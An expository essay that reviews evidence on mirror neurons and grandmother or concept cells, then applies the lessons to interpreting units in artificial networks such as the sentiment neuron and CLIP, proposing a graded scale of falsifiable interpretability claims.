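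Researchers can briefly disrupt a small area of a person's brain with magnetic pulses. John Michael and colleagues did this in 2014 and found that disrupting the hand area of premotor cortex made people worse at tasks about hand actions, while disrupting the mouth area affected performance on tasks about mouth actions. The simplest of the three kinds of task required people only to recognize which action they had seen, another also required them to match the action to an object, and the hardest required them to choose the object that made sense in the context.

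Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, noted that the disruption had not affected the harder tasks significantly more than the simplest one. Since all three tasks required people to perceive the action, a problem with perception alone could explain the results. In their reply, *Unconvincing statistical and functional inferences*, Michael and colleagues agreed that these areas probably specialize in fairly low-level information about movement, but argued that such information can contribute to judgments about a person's goals. So the two sides largely agreed on what the areas do, but disagreed about whether to count it as part of understanding.

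Patri and colleagues (2020) provided some of the best evidence for a role in reading intentions. Their participants watched a hand reach for an object and judged the intention from the way the hand moved. Disrupting part of the left inferior parietal lobule made them worse at this, while disrupting the inferior frontal gyrus did not. Disruption had little effect when they instead judged the height of the wrist in the same movements. Participants whose parietal cortex was disrupted still based their judgments on details of the movement, but the way they used those details matched the actual intentions less well.

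This is a causal effect on a measured ability, which the monkey recordings didn't establish. But it concerns a narrow kind of intention. The movements contained information about what the person was going to do, so the task was partly to tell similar movements apart. Inferring why someone has opened a window often requires information that isn't in the movement.

In *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022) tried to separate the two abilities. They showed 36 people a phrase followed by a picture of a hand and asked whether the two matched. The phrase described either the action, such as "to turn", or the intention behind it, such as "to open". The pictures were the same in both conditions. In separate blocks, the researchers disrupted the left inferior frontal gyrus or stimulated a control site at the top of the head.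 A second task used pictures of household appliances.

Disrupting the frontal area slowed judgments about hands by roughly 97 milliseconds compared with the control site, and judgments about appliances by about 39. It slowed people by about 102 milliseconds when identifying actions and 93 when identifying intentions, so there was no sign of extra slowing for intentions. The effect on a person's judgments about intentions depended on the effect on their judgments about actions. In a second experiment, brain scans showed widespread activity in mirror areas, including parietal cortex, when people identified actions. Identifying intentions added no separate response there but involved areas associated with thinking about other people's minds.

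These results don't directly contradict Patri's, because the magnetic pulses targeted different areas and still pictures contain less information about movement than videos. The pictures also showed mimed grasps, which monkey mirror neurons barely respond to. Together, the two studies suggest that parts of the mirror system help people extract information from movement, and that people can use this information when judging intentions. Neither study tested individual mirror neurons, since the pulses affected every type of cell in the area.

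### Can anyone test "understanding from the inside"?

Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia's other defense distinguishes visual labeling from understanding "from the inside". This distinction can't be tested as long as understanding from the inside is defined by mirror neuron activity. Steinhorst and Funke argue that researchers would need to measure understanding separately from that activity and also show that the two kinds differ as proposed.

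The idea of understanding an action "from the inside" can be made testable. Hickok discusses a suggestion by Mahon and Caramazza that motor experience can enrich a concept that exists without it. A saxophonist might notice that a player is holding the instrument badly, while someone who has never played sees only that the person is playing. Researchers could specify such a judgment in advance and test it on people who have seen the action equally often, only some of whom have performed it. If temporarily disrupting motor areas removed the performers' advantage, that would be evidence that motor knowledge helps with the judgment. It would also give "from the inside" a meaning that doesn't depend on mirror neurons.

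The revised theory also emphasizes goals, but copying a movement internally isn't enough to identify its goal. Hickok points out that tipping a bottle over a glass could count as pouring, filling, emptying or spilling. Different movements can also serve the same goal, since a person can fill a glass at a tap, dip it in a lake or ask someone else to fill it.

Press and colleagues accept this and suggest how a mirror system could still help. If a person in the street raises a hand, an observer uses the context to guess why, perhaps to hail a taxi or swat a wasp. The observer's motor system then predicts the movement that should follow, and the observer revises the guess if the actual movement differs. In this account, called predictive coding, mirror neurons contribute to an inference that also depends on context and knowledge. This proposal is more reasonable than the original, but it gives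 the mirror system a much smaller role.

### The associative account

Cecilia Heyes and her colleagues developed the main alternative theory of where mirror neurons come from, the associative account. *Mirror Neurons* (Cook, Bird and colleagues, 2014) sets it out at length. In this account, cells that respond to the sight of actions at first have only weak and unsystematic connections to cells that produce movements. When a child watches her own hand grasp something, the visual and motor cells for grasping are active together, which strengthens the connection between them. Eventually the sight of grasping activates the motor cells even when the hand belongs to someone else.

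A child can't see her own face, so she needs a mirror or another person to connect the sight of a facial expression with making it. Adults often imitate babies, and people often react to the same event in the same way, so she can see an action around the time she performs it. For the learning to happen, seeing an action has to make performing it more likely, or the reverse; it isn't enough for the two to happen close together.

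The account explains the reversed finger responses and the cells that fire at the sound of ripping paper, a response that could hardly have evolved in monkeys. It also implies, as Heyes told Shepherd, that mirror neurons are easy to create and change. According to Catmur and colleagues, it could reverse the proposed explanation of autism, since reduced mirror responses might result from having had less of the relevant social experience rather than cause social difficulties.

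Mirror neurons can be useful even if their responses are learned, because how a cell acquired its response doesn't determine what the brain uses it for. People have to learn to read, for example, but the brain areas that learn to recognize letters still do something important. Press and colleagues make this point about mirror neurons and criticize those who treat evidence for learning as evidence against any role in understanding.

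Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, reviewed about ten years of research on both. They concluded that mirror areas contribute to the low-level processing of observed actions, such as distinguishing types of grip, but not to high-level interpretation, such as inferring intentions. The lecture handout *Motor Mindreading?* quotes an example from their review, in which these areas represent the action of opening a particular bottle rather than the general goal "to open".

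They did find strong evidence that mirror areas help people copy body movements, and compelling evidence that the motor system helps people distinguish speech sounds in noisy conditions. It was still unclear whether mirror neurons in particular cause the speech effect. Researchers had looked for evidence of the "broken mirror" theory of autism in both behavior and brain measurements, and had found none.

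### A broader definition of mirror neurons

*Mirror neurons 30 years later* (Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues, 2022) is a more favorable review from Parma, with Gallese as a co-author. It describes basic agreement that mirror areas are involved in perceiving actions, distinguishing speech sounds and imitating. It still gives mirroring an important role in social interaction, but its account of the cells is quite different from the one in 1996.

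The original criteria for mirror neurons excluded cells that responded to objects alone, to tools or to moving things that weren't alive. Later studies found all these responses in F5 mirror neurons. Bonini and colleagues say that researchers would have found far fewer mirror neurons in recent large recordings if they had applied the original criteria strictly. The close match between responses to seen and performed actions, which inspired the name, now seems to be mostly a property of groups of cells. About 20% of F5 cells that respond to observed hand actions don't fire when the monkey performs an action in the dark.

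Bonini and colleagues consider the origin of mirror neurons unresolved. They accept that experience shapes the cells, but argue that genes may prepare the brain for this learning. For example, monkeys with one genetic variant lack cells that respond to others' actions in part of the frontal cortex, although the variant doesn't impair associative learning. Bonini and colleagues doubt that direct evidence will ever settle the question, partly because some relevant experience may occur before birth.

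More recent recordings also focus on groups of cells. *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions* (2026) reports recordings from 433 premotor cells in macaques and classifies 285 (66%) as mirror neurons because they were active both when the monkey performed an action and when it observed one. Gallese and colleagues had found only 17%, but they used stricter criteria and a different sample. *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* (2025) compared performance and observation in three monkeys and found that the patterns of activity across cells changed over time but carried similar signals in the two conditions. The number of mirror neurons found therefore depends heavily on the definition, and we learn little about what a cell contributes by classifying it as one.

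### Aggression cells in mice

Researchers can test what cells do more directly in mice. Yang, Bayless and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothalamic neurons that mirror aggression*, found cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, that were active both when a mouse fought and when it watched other mice fight. They then used genetic methods to manipulate the cells that had been active during watching. Silencing these cells reduced fighting, and activating them triggered aggression, even toward the mouse's own reflection.

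This is much stronger causal evidence than the early monkey studies had. But the researchers changed the mouse's own fighting. They didn't show that the cells let a mouse understand a fight between others. The cells might instead reflect a rise in the mouse's own aggression caused by watching the fight.

Later work makes this possibility more plausible. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) recorded cells in the same region while mice watched aggression. They described the activity of the whole group as a position along a line, which they think represents how intense and lasting an aggressive state is. When they briefly stimulated cells that contributed to this pattern, the activity moved along the line and tended to stay there. On this reading, a cell that is active in both situations is part of a population that tracks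 the animal's own state, so we don't need to treat it as a detector of other animals' aggression.

### The 2026 recordings from two people

Brown University's *Brain-computer interface study sheds light on neural activity during observation* (2026) describes recordings from single neurons in the motor cortex of two people who had lost the use of their arms and legs. Surgeons had implanted the electrodes as part of the BrainGate trial, which develops ways to control devices through brain activity. The participants watched animations of a realistic human hand, a humanlike robot hand, a three-pronged claw and a cube, each acting as a "hand" that closed in a pinch or a fist-like grip.

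The human hand produced the strongest response, and the response fell gradually as the hands looked less human. More cells responded to the more humanlike hands, and individual cells fired faster for them. When participants tried to make the grip themselves while watching, all four hands produced similar levels of activity.

In another session, the participants watched moving dots arranged like a hand. One of them suddenly recognized the hand and said, "Oh, I figured it out." His motor cortex then responded more strongly, even though the experimenters hadn't told him what the dots were. So what he believed he was seeing affected the response, and the motor activity seems to have followed recognition in this case, though the observation comes from one person in an exploratory session.

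Lead author Jacob Gusman concluded that the activity is a network effect and isn't driven by specialized "mirror neuron" cells. The graded responses fit this better than the idea of cells that switch on only for human actions. They don't completely rule out a specialized class, since specialized cells can also respond by degrees. The recordings also came from the motor cortex of only two people, so they can't show that no such class exists in other areas.

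### Which conclusions failed

The recordings never justified inferring an animal's understanding from a cell's firing. When researchers measured understanding in people, they found that motor activity contributes to identifying actions and, in Patri's study, to reading intentions from details of movement, but they did not find that it is the general basis of understanding. Strong versions of the extension to speech fail because people with severe damage to speech production can still understand words, and the broken-mirror explanation of autism has failed its tests. The evidence also counts against the assumption that a matching response is an inborn and fixed property of a special type of cell, although the role of genes is still open.

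The original observation has held up. Independent laboratories have repeatedly found cells, in several species and brain areas, that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees someone else perform one. The cells' responses can depend on things the animal knows about but can't see, such as an object behind a screen.

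## Grandmother cells: what a very selective response shows

Grandmother cells are hypothetical neurons that each stand for one familiar person or thing. It is hard to establish what a candidate cell responds to, because a recording session covers only a tiny part of what a person knows. This problem comes before the one in the mirror neuron dispute, which was mostly about what function the cells' responses to actions serve.

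### A hypothesis and a joke

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed such cells in 1967. Hubel and Wiesel had found that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly specific shapes, and Konorski supposed that this trend continues until single cells respond to whole faces, hands or animals. He called them "gnostic" units, from the Greek for knowledge. Gross (2002) explains in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* that Konorski also drew on studies of brain damage. Monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area low on the side of the brain, had trouble telling objects apart by sight, and some people with brain damage stop recognizing faces in particular.

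The name "grandmother cell" came from a joke. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT who hadn't heard of Konorski's idea, told his students about a fictional neurosurgeon called Akakhi Akakhievitch. The surgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed", in a photograph or a caricature. He removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy still understands what a mother is, but he can't remember his own. He remembers a red dress that used to walk around the house, but not who wore it. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells.

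Even in the joke, thousands of cells stand for one person, so losing a few would make no difference. Akakhievitch tests his claim by removing the cells, a test no one has run on real candidates for grandmother cells.

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that a small number of cells, rather than one or very many, together represent what a person sees. He thought a single cell couldn't represent every aspect of it. William James had speculated in 1890 about a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached, so Barlow called his cells "cardinal" cells, because there are more cardinals than popes. He wrote that only a few would be active at a time, but "each of these says a lot when it is active".

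By then Gross and his colleagues had found cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively for hands or faces. Konorski saw them as confirmation. Gross thinks most of these cells don't qualify as grandmother cells, because even the most selective ones usually fire, though more weakly, for a variety of other faces. Different cells also respond to different aspects of a face, which suggests that a group of cells together distinguishes one face from another.

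The term "grandmother cell" became popular before scientists agreed on what it meant. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces it from joke to metaphor to textbook entry. Scientists used it both for a cell that responds to one's own grandmother and for one that responds to grandmothers generally, and they never agreed on whether the cell should also respond to her voice or her perfume. Barwich quotes vision researchers who doubted that such cells existed but had "no good alternative to offer".

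### The 2005 recordings

The best-known candidates for grandmother cells came from people. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight patients with epilepsy that drugs couldn't control. To find where the seizures started, surgeons had implanted electrodes that reached the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

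In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the researchers chose after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The researchers identified the pictures that had produced a response, and in a later session they showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things, along with single pictures of others. This second set averaged about 89 pictures, but only about 14 people or things appeared in more than one.

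A unit counted as responding if its median response to at least one picture was at least two spikes and exceeded the unit's average baseline activity by five standard deviations. The response was the number of spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared.

| | All units | Single cells | Multi-units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 | 343 | 650 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 | 64 | 68 |
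| Responded consistently to different pictures of a person or thing | 51 | 30 | 21 |
| Did so for only one person or thing | 43 | 28 | 15 |

The 993 signals include multi-units, which the researchers couldn't separate into individual cells, so 993 is not a count of cells. Of the 343 signals that came from single cells, 28 (about 8%) responded consistently to one person or thing.

One of these neurons, in a patient's left hippocampus, became known as the "Jennifer Aniston neuron". It fired for all seven pictures of the actress on her own and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures, including pictures of her with Brad Pitt.

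Quian Quiroga and colleagues scored how well each unit picked out a person. The score is equivalent to the chance that a random picture of the person produced more spikes than a random picture of something else, with ties counting as half. The Aniston cell scored 1.00, and a unit whose response didn't depend on identity would score about 0.5. The 51 consistent units ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. For the lowest-scoring unit, the picture of something else produced more spikes in roughly a quarter of these comparisons.

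Another patient had a cell that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. It also responded to her written name, which looks nothing like her face. Eight of the 132 responsive units responded selectively both to pictures of a person or thing and to its written name. A multi-unit in the hippocampus responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House, so its activity followed what the patient thought the building was.

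Quian Quiroga and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to imply "single neurons coding uniquely for discrete percepts". Some units had responded to more than one person or thing, and the sessions were too short to try more than a tiny portion of possible pictures. They also thought that each cell probably responds to other things, because they had found an effective picture so quickly. They suggested that the cells help store long-term memories. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally, so perception doesn't seem to depend on these cells.

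Popular accounts were less careful. Scientific American's *One Person, One Neuron?* reported a neuron that "fires only when the actor Halle Berry comes into view", although her printed name alone activated it. The magazine later published an article by the discoverers under the headline *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, but in the text they argued that finding one neuron for Jennifer Aniston strongly suggests that there are more.

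### What a hundred pictures can establish

An invented example shows how easily a cell can look more selective than it is. Suppose a person knows 20,000 people, places and things, and a cell responds to 100 of them, or 0.5%. Researchers pick 100 of the 20,000 at random and show one picture of each. The chances that the cell responds to none of them, and to exactly one, are:

$$P(0) = 0.995^{100} \approx 0.61, \qquad P(1) = 100 \times 0.005 \times 0.995^{99} \approx 0.30$$

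The chance of at least one response is therefore about 0.39. Of the cells that respond at all, 77% (0.30 divided by 0.39) respond to exactly one picture. Each of these looks like a cell for one thing, though it would also respond to 99 others.

A true grandmother cell would rarely turn up in this experiment. It responds to one thing out of 20,000, and the chance that this thing is among the 100 pictures is 0.5%. If grandmother cells and cells that respond to 100 things were equally common, about 98% of the cells that responded to exactly one picture would be the second kind. So finding the Aniston cell so quickly is evidence that it doesn't respond only to her.

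More pictures of Aniston would test whether the cell responds to her consistently, not whether it responds to anything else. Showing 1,000 different things would test that better, and only about 3% of the responding cells in the example would still seem to respond to only one of them. But showing each picture six times, for one second each time, would take 100 minutes without breaks, and the real sessions lasted about 30.

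The researchers in 2005 used pictures of famous or personally familiar subjects rather than a random selection, and followed up on those that drew responses, so the percentages in the example don't apply directly to their cells. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) estimated the fraction properly, using 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients. From the number of responses they saw, they concluded that a typical cell most likely responds to between 0.2% and 1% of things.

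The average estimate was that a typical picture activates 0.54% of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe, or around 5 million out of about a billion. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of those kinds.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. Waydo and colleagues treated each cell as either responding or not responding, and used the same strict threshold as in 2005. With a looser threshold of three standard deviations, the average rose to 1.2%. They also assumed that cells respond independently and that all cells are equally selective. The assumption of equal selectivity looks doubtful. For an average session, their model predicted that about 16 units would respond to at least one picture, but only about 8 did. The number of pictures that produced a response was close to the prediction. Waydo and colleagues were satisfied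 with the overall fit, but the shortfall in responding units suggests that some cells are much less responsive than others.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Some silent units might have nothing to do with representing objects, in which case the remaining cells respond to more things than the estimate implies. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised it to 0.9%. But electrodes miss many cells that stay silent throughout a session, and familiar pictures may produce more responses than unfamiliar ones would. For the last two reasons, Waydo and colleagues considered their figure an upper limit.

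They also considered whether the cells signal that something is recent or familiar, whatever it is. Each cell might then respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time. Millions of cells would still respond to each picture.

### How much turns on the definition

Most neuroscientists believe the brain uses distributed codes, in which a pattern across many units represents each thing and each unit takes part in many patterns. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers disagrees, and counts himself among "a few oddballs" who take grandmother cells seriously. In a 2009 review, he argued that highly selective recordings fit single-cell codes better than many had assumed.

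Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that a code is single-cell or distributed only relative to a particular set of things. Their example is a model of reading with units for letters and units for words. The unit for "m" is dedicated to one letter, but the letter units form a distributed code for words. The word "time" activates the "m" unit along with three others, and the "m" unit is also active for other words with "m" in the same position.

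Recordings may not distinguish the two kinds of code either. In the same model, the word "blur" strongly activates its own unit and partly activates the unit for "blue". Theories of single-cell codes also usually assume that several cells represent the same thing. So under both theories, each thing activates several cells and each cell responds to several things.

Bowers answered that what matters is what a neuron "codes for", not everything it "responds to". Plaut and McClelland took this as a claim about where the knowledge is. Removing the unit for "time" from the reading model leaves it unable to recognize "time" as a word, even though the letter units are intact. If this is what Bowers means, the evidence has to come from removing cells or tracing their connections, not just from finding a cell that fires for one face in a set.

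They also asked how the brain could have a dedicated cell for everything it recognizes. Bowers can recognize a piece of toast he has never seen, so his recognition must depend on experience with other pieces of toast. A single cell for toast in general would leave out differences that sometimes matter, such as how brown a piece is. With a distributed code, similar pieces of toast can have overlapping patterns, and experience can adjust the overlap.

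In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers considers this a caricature. His theory covers only familiar categories, so McClelland needs a cell for the particular tulip on his table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a cell for tulips in general would be enough. Such a cell may also respond weakly to similar things, as long as only the thing it represents pushes it above a threshold.

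Bowers makes the same complaint about experiments. In 2017 Chang and Tsao found that face cells in monkeys each respond to one dimension along which faces vary, and that the combined activity of about 200 cells was enough to identify a face. They concluded that single cells don't encode individual faces. But the monkeys were looking at human faces they didn't know, and Bowers points out that nobody expects a monkey to have a dedicated cell for a stranger. Bowers, Martin and Gale repeat the objection more generally in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. The objection is fair, but an experiment's failure to rule out grandmother cells isn't evidence for them.

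Bowers had also suggested that the 50 to 150 things in Waydo's estimate might all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland showed that this doesn't work, because if a cell for one person responded to 0.2% of all the things there are to recognize, there would be only 500 such things.

Other evidence for distributed codes comes from outside the medial temporal lobe. In 1995 Edmund Rolls and Martin Tovee reported an average sparseness of about 33% for cells in the superior temporal sulcus of monkeys, compared with Waydo's 0.54%. Bowers cites a reanalysis by Mike Page, who argues that a grandmother cell theory predicts some of Rolls's main results. In *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010), Quian Quiroga and Kreiman suggest measuring how many things cells respond to instead of sorting codes into types. They think the brain probably uses distributed codes in early sensory areas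 and sparser ones higher up.

Asim Roy, who studies information systems, makes the boldest claim for single cells. His *A theory of the brain* (2012) proposes that the brain uses single-cell codes widely, starting from the earliest stages of processing. His criterion is whether a cell has "meaning and interpretation" on its own. A year later, *An extension of the localist representation theory* added that grandmother cells are also widespread. But a researcher's ability to interpret a cell doesn't establish that the rest of the brain uses it the same way. A cell that responds to vertical lines is easy to interpret, but the brain might use it only in combination with thousands of others.

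These people are often arguing about different claims:

| What "grandmother cell" means | How it fares |
|---|---|
| One cell for each person or thing | Almost certainly false, since an electrode would practically never find the cell |
| Many cells for each, responding to nothing else | Some candidates fail, and no session is long enough to confirm the others |
| A cell that responds most strongly to one familiar thing, and less to similar ones | Fits some recordings, but so does a sparse distributed code |
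| Any cell that a researcher can interpret on its own | True of many cells, and compatible with nearly any theory |

The joke about Akakhievitch suggests a test that doesn't depend on these definitions, which is to look for people who have lost the ability to recognize just one familiar thing. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) reports that no such case is on record and argues that grandmother cells therefore have no causal role. The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighboring cells in the medial temporal lobe tend to respond to unrelated things. The cells that respond to one person are therefore probably scattered among others, so no stroke would destroy only those cells.

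In *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich treats grandmother cells as an idea that failed because it was too vague, not because anyone disproved it. She argues that the vagueness hid differences between the mechanisms that could produce a selective response. Roy (2020), in a commentary on the paper, disputes that the idea failed. The recordings support a weaker claim, that some human cells respond to a person's identity across very different pictures, and that each of these cells responds to a small fraction of the things known to the person being recorded.

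### Associated people, mixed responses and context

Quian Quiroga has long held that these cells, now usually called concept cells, are not grandmother cells. One reason is that many of them respond to more than one thing. The Aniston cell seemed very selective at first, but the next day it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. A cell that fired for Luke Skywalker's picture and for his written and spoken name also fired for Yoda. Another cell responded to Quian Quiroga himself and to three colleagues who had worked with the patient.

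One can always make the label fit by broadening it, for example by calling the second cell a Jedi cell. Quian Quiroga regards that as an argument about words. He is more interested in the fact that the things a cell responds to are usually related, which would make sense if the cells help people link things in memory. If so, a set of unrelated celebrities is a poor test of selectivity, because the other people most likely to activate an Aniston cell are those the patient connects with her.

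Cells elsewhere in the brain respond to combinations that are much harder to name. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analyzed recordings made from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys as they remembered sequences of two objects for one of two tasks. Many cells had mixed selectivity. A cell's response to an object could depend on the monkey's task in a way that wasn't just the sum of one response to the object and another to the task.

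Such a cell looks messy, but it can make a computation possible. Suppose a monkey should press a lever for a cup in task 1 and for a ball in task 2, but not the other way round. Let $c$ be 1 for a cup and 0 for a ball, and let $t$ be 1 in task 1 and 0 in task 2. No weighted sum of $c$ and $t$ is higher for both correct combinations than for both incorrect ones. If there is also a cell that is active only for a cup in task 1, with activity $m$, then the sum

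$$1 - c - t + 2m$$

is 1 when the monkey should press and 0 when it shouldn't. Calling this third cell a "cup cell" would miss what makes it useful.

Rigotti and colleagues removed each cell's average preference for a feature, such as the task, from the data and could still work out that feature from the cells' combined activity. When the monkeys made mistakes, the activity contained fewer of the distinctions that come from mixed responses. This links mixed responses to how well the monkeys did, though only as a correlation.

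Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether a concept cell's response depends on the situation by telling patients two different stories about the same person or place. Of the cells that initially responded to the person or place, 97% responded regardless of the story while the patients were learning it, and 100% did so during recall. According to Lab Manager's *Possible foundations of human intelligence observed for the first time*, the data came from nine patients, and Quian Quiroga called the result the opposite of what researchers had observed in other species. In rodents, hippocampal responses depend heavily on context. However, two stories cover only a limited range of contexts, and this experiment differs from a rat running through a maze in more than species.

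People remember where they met someone, so the brain must represent context as well as the person. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found that separate groups of cells respond to the item and to the context, and that their coordinated activity supports memory for the two together. *Concept and location neurons in the human brain* also describes concept cells as providing the "what" of a memory and other cells as providing the "where". So even if single cells respond very selectively to a person, the memory of meeting her depends on several groups of cells.

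*Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes concept cells as building blocks of memories of events, and contrasts them with the more distributed representations in the outer layers of the brain that support general knowledge. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) found that when these cells become active again during sleep, their activity reflects what happened in an event but not the order in which it happened. Both papers fit a role in memory better than the older idea of a cell that recognizes grandmothers.

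### The idea in artificial networks

In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training text had no labels marking reviews as positive or negative, but one of the network's 4,096 units had high values in positive reviews and low values in negative ones. It became known as the "sentiment neuron". Using this unit alone, the researchers classified about 92% of a set of movie reviews correctly, compared with about 93% using all the units. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value while the network was generating text, it produced positive or negative reviews, respectively.

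This looked like a single unit that contained the network's knowledge of sentiment. In 2019 Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest tested this by removing the unit from a sentiment classifier's inputs. The classifier did almost as well without it, and sometimes better. A classifier using 100 randomly chosen units also did better than one using only the sentiment neuron. The unit carried information about sentiment, but so did many others, and nobody could have learned that from this unit's responses alone. Because they removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs, the result leaves open how much the network relied on it when generating text.

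Four years after the sentiment neuron was reported, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI explicitly compared concept cells with units in CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. One unit, which they likened to the Halle Berry cell, responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the word "spider". Another responded most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, much as the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow.

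CLIP's neurons and the patients' cells are similar, but only in how they respond. CLIP was trained to give matching images and text similar representations, which directly encouraged it to treat a picture and a word alike. This also led to mistakes that people don't make. When the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A patient whose cell fires for both Halle Berry's face and her printed name can still tell a photograph of her from a piece of paper with her name on it.

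## Step one: write the label as a claim that could be false

The first step in attributing a function to a unit is to replace its name with a claim that could be false, and to decide before testing it which result would count against it. Names like "Jennifer Aniston neuron" and "deception feature" can't be contradicted by an experiment. A testable claim would be "This feature is active on at least 80% of passages in which someone lies, and on at most 5% of other passages", because a test on a thousand new passages could show that it is false.

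Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, asked for claims that could be proven false before anyone was labeling features by the million. They illustrate this by rewriting one hypothesis about artificial neurons that respond selectively to some property of the input. Their first version, that such neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, is too vague to test. The next predicts only that selective neurons exist, but they could exist in a network that doesn't need them. A better version predicts that removing them lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts which errors should appear. Removing neurons selective for curves should hurt accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a rival hypothesis. If the network relies more on patterns across many neurons, removing the pattern for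 curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

Both experiments in this last version remove something, which tests whether the network needed it. Testing sufficiency would require adding the pattern and seeing whether the behavior follows, so this version doesn't quite separate necessity from sufficiency, although Leavitt and Morcos write that it does. Still, it specifies a particular intervention, a measurable outcome and a competing explanation, all of which the label "deception feature" lacks.

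### A scale of claims

The scale below combines distinctions from three schemes published in 2026. X is the concept in the label, and a hard negative is an input that looks as if it contains X but doesn't.

| Level | Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The unit is active on these inputs | A recording, with the inputs and the activity threshold stated | A repeat recording gives different activity |
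| 2 | It carries information about X in general | Its activity predicts X on new, varied inputs, including hard negatives | It is just as active on hard negatives, or its activity stops predicting X on new kinds of text |
| 3 | The model uses that information | Changing the unit changes behavior related to X as predicted, and more than comparable changes elsewhere do | A random change of the same size does as much, or the effect runs through a route the model doesn't normally use |
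| 4 | The unit performs a stated operation | The operation correctly predicts which later activity changes, how, and what stays the same | A rival operation predicts the results better |
| 5 | It is necessary or sufficient for a capacity | The capacity disappears without the unit, or activating the unit produces it, across the situations the claim covers | The capacity survives removal, or activation fails to produce it |
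| 6 | The same holds in other models | The same tests succeed in those models | They fail in a model the claim covers |

The Aniston cell's response to seven photographs is a level 1 finding. "It responds only to Aniston" is a level 2 claim, which proved false the next day when the cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow.

The difference between carrying information and using it is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the requests in a test set, but 90% of those on which feature $F$ is active. Someone who knows $F$'s activity can then predict refusals fairly well. Now suppose researchers switch $F$ on for every request and the model still refuses 30%:

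$$P(\text{refuse} \mid F \text{ on}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{refuse} \mid \mathrm{do}(F \text{ on})) = 0.3$$

The "do" means the researchers set the value themselves. In this invented case, switching $F$ on doesn't cause refusals. An earlier component might respond to any mention of weapons and trigger both $F$ and the refusal.

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three activity values, where the model's output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The second value is zero for both inputs, so only the third accounts for the difference. A researcher then patches the direction (1, 1, 0) from A into B. B's activity becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, matching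 A's. The patch looks like a success, but B's third value is still 0. The output rose because the patch used A's first value to set B's second, which the model doesn't do by itself. A level 3 claim is about the model as it normally runs, so this result doesn't establish one.

Level 4 requires choosing between a neuron's possible functions. OpenAI's period neuron could have been signaling a capital letter or counting sentences. Removing it could disrupt the text in either case, but raising its activity should have different effects. If the neuron counts sentences, a model that has to write five sentences should stop early. If it signals capitals, the effect should appear at the next word.

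The sentiment neuron failed at level 5 because it wasn't a necessary part of a sentiment classifier, which did almost as well without it. A level 6 claim can be false even when the claims at every lower level are true. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) reports that barn owls and gerbils both work out where a sound comes from, but their brains use different algorithms.

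### How the published schemes differ

Most of the divisions come from principles by Hu and colleagues, who separate information that is present from information that the system uses, and an effect on behavior from the role that explains it. For the first distinction, they cite a study of human vision in which signals across much of the visual system revealed the category of a picture, but only some of these signals predicted how people categorized it. They also separate each component's role from how the components depend on each other, which matters for circuits.

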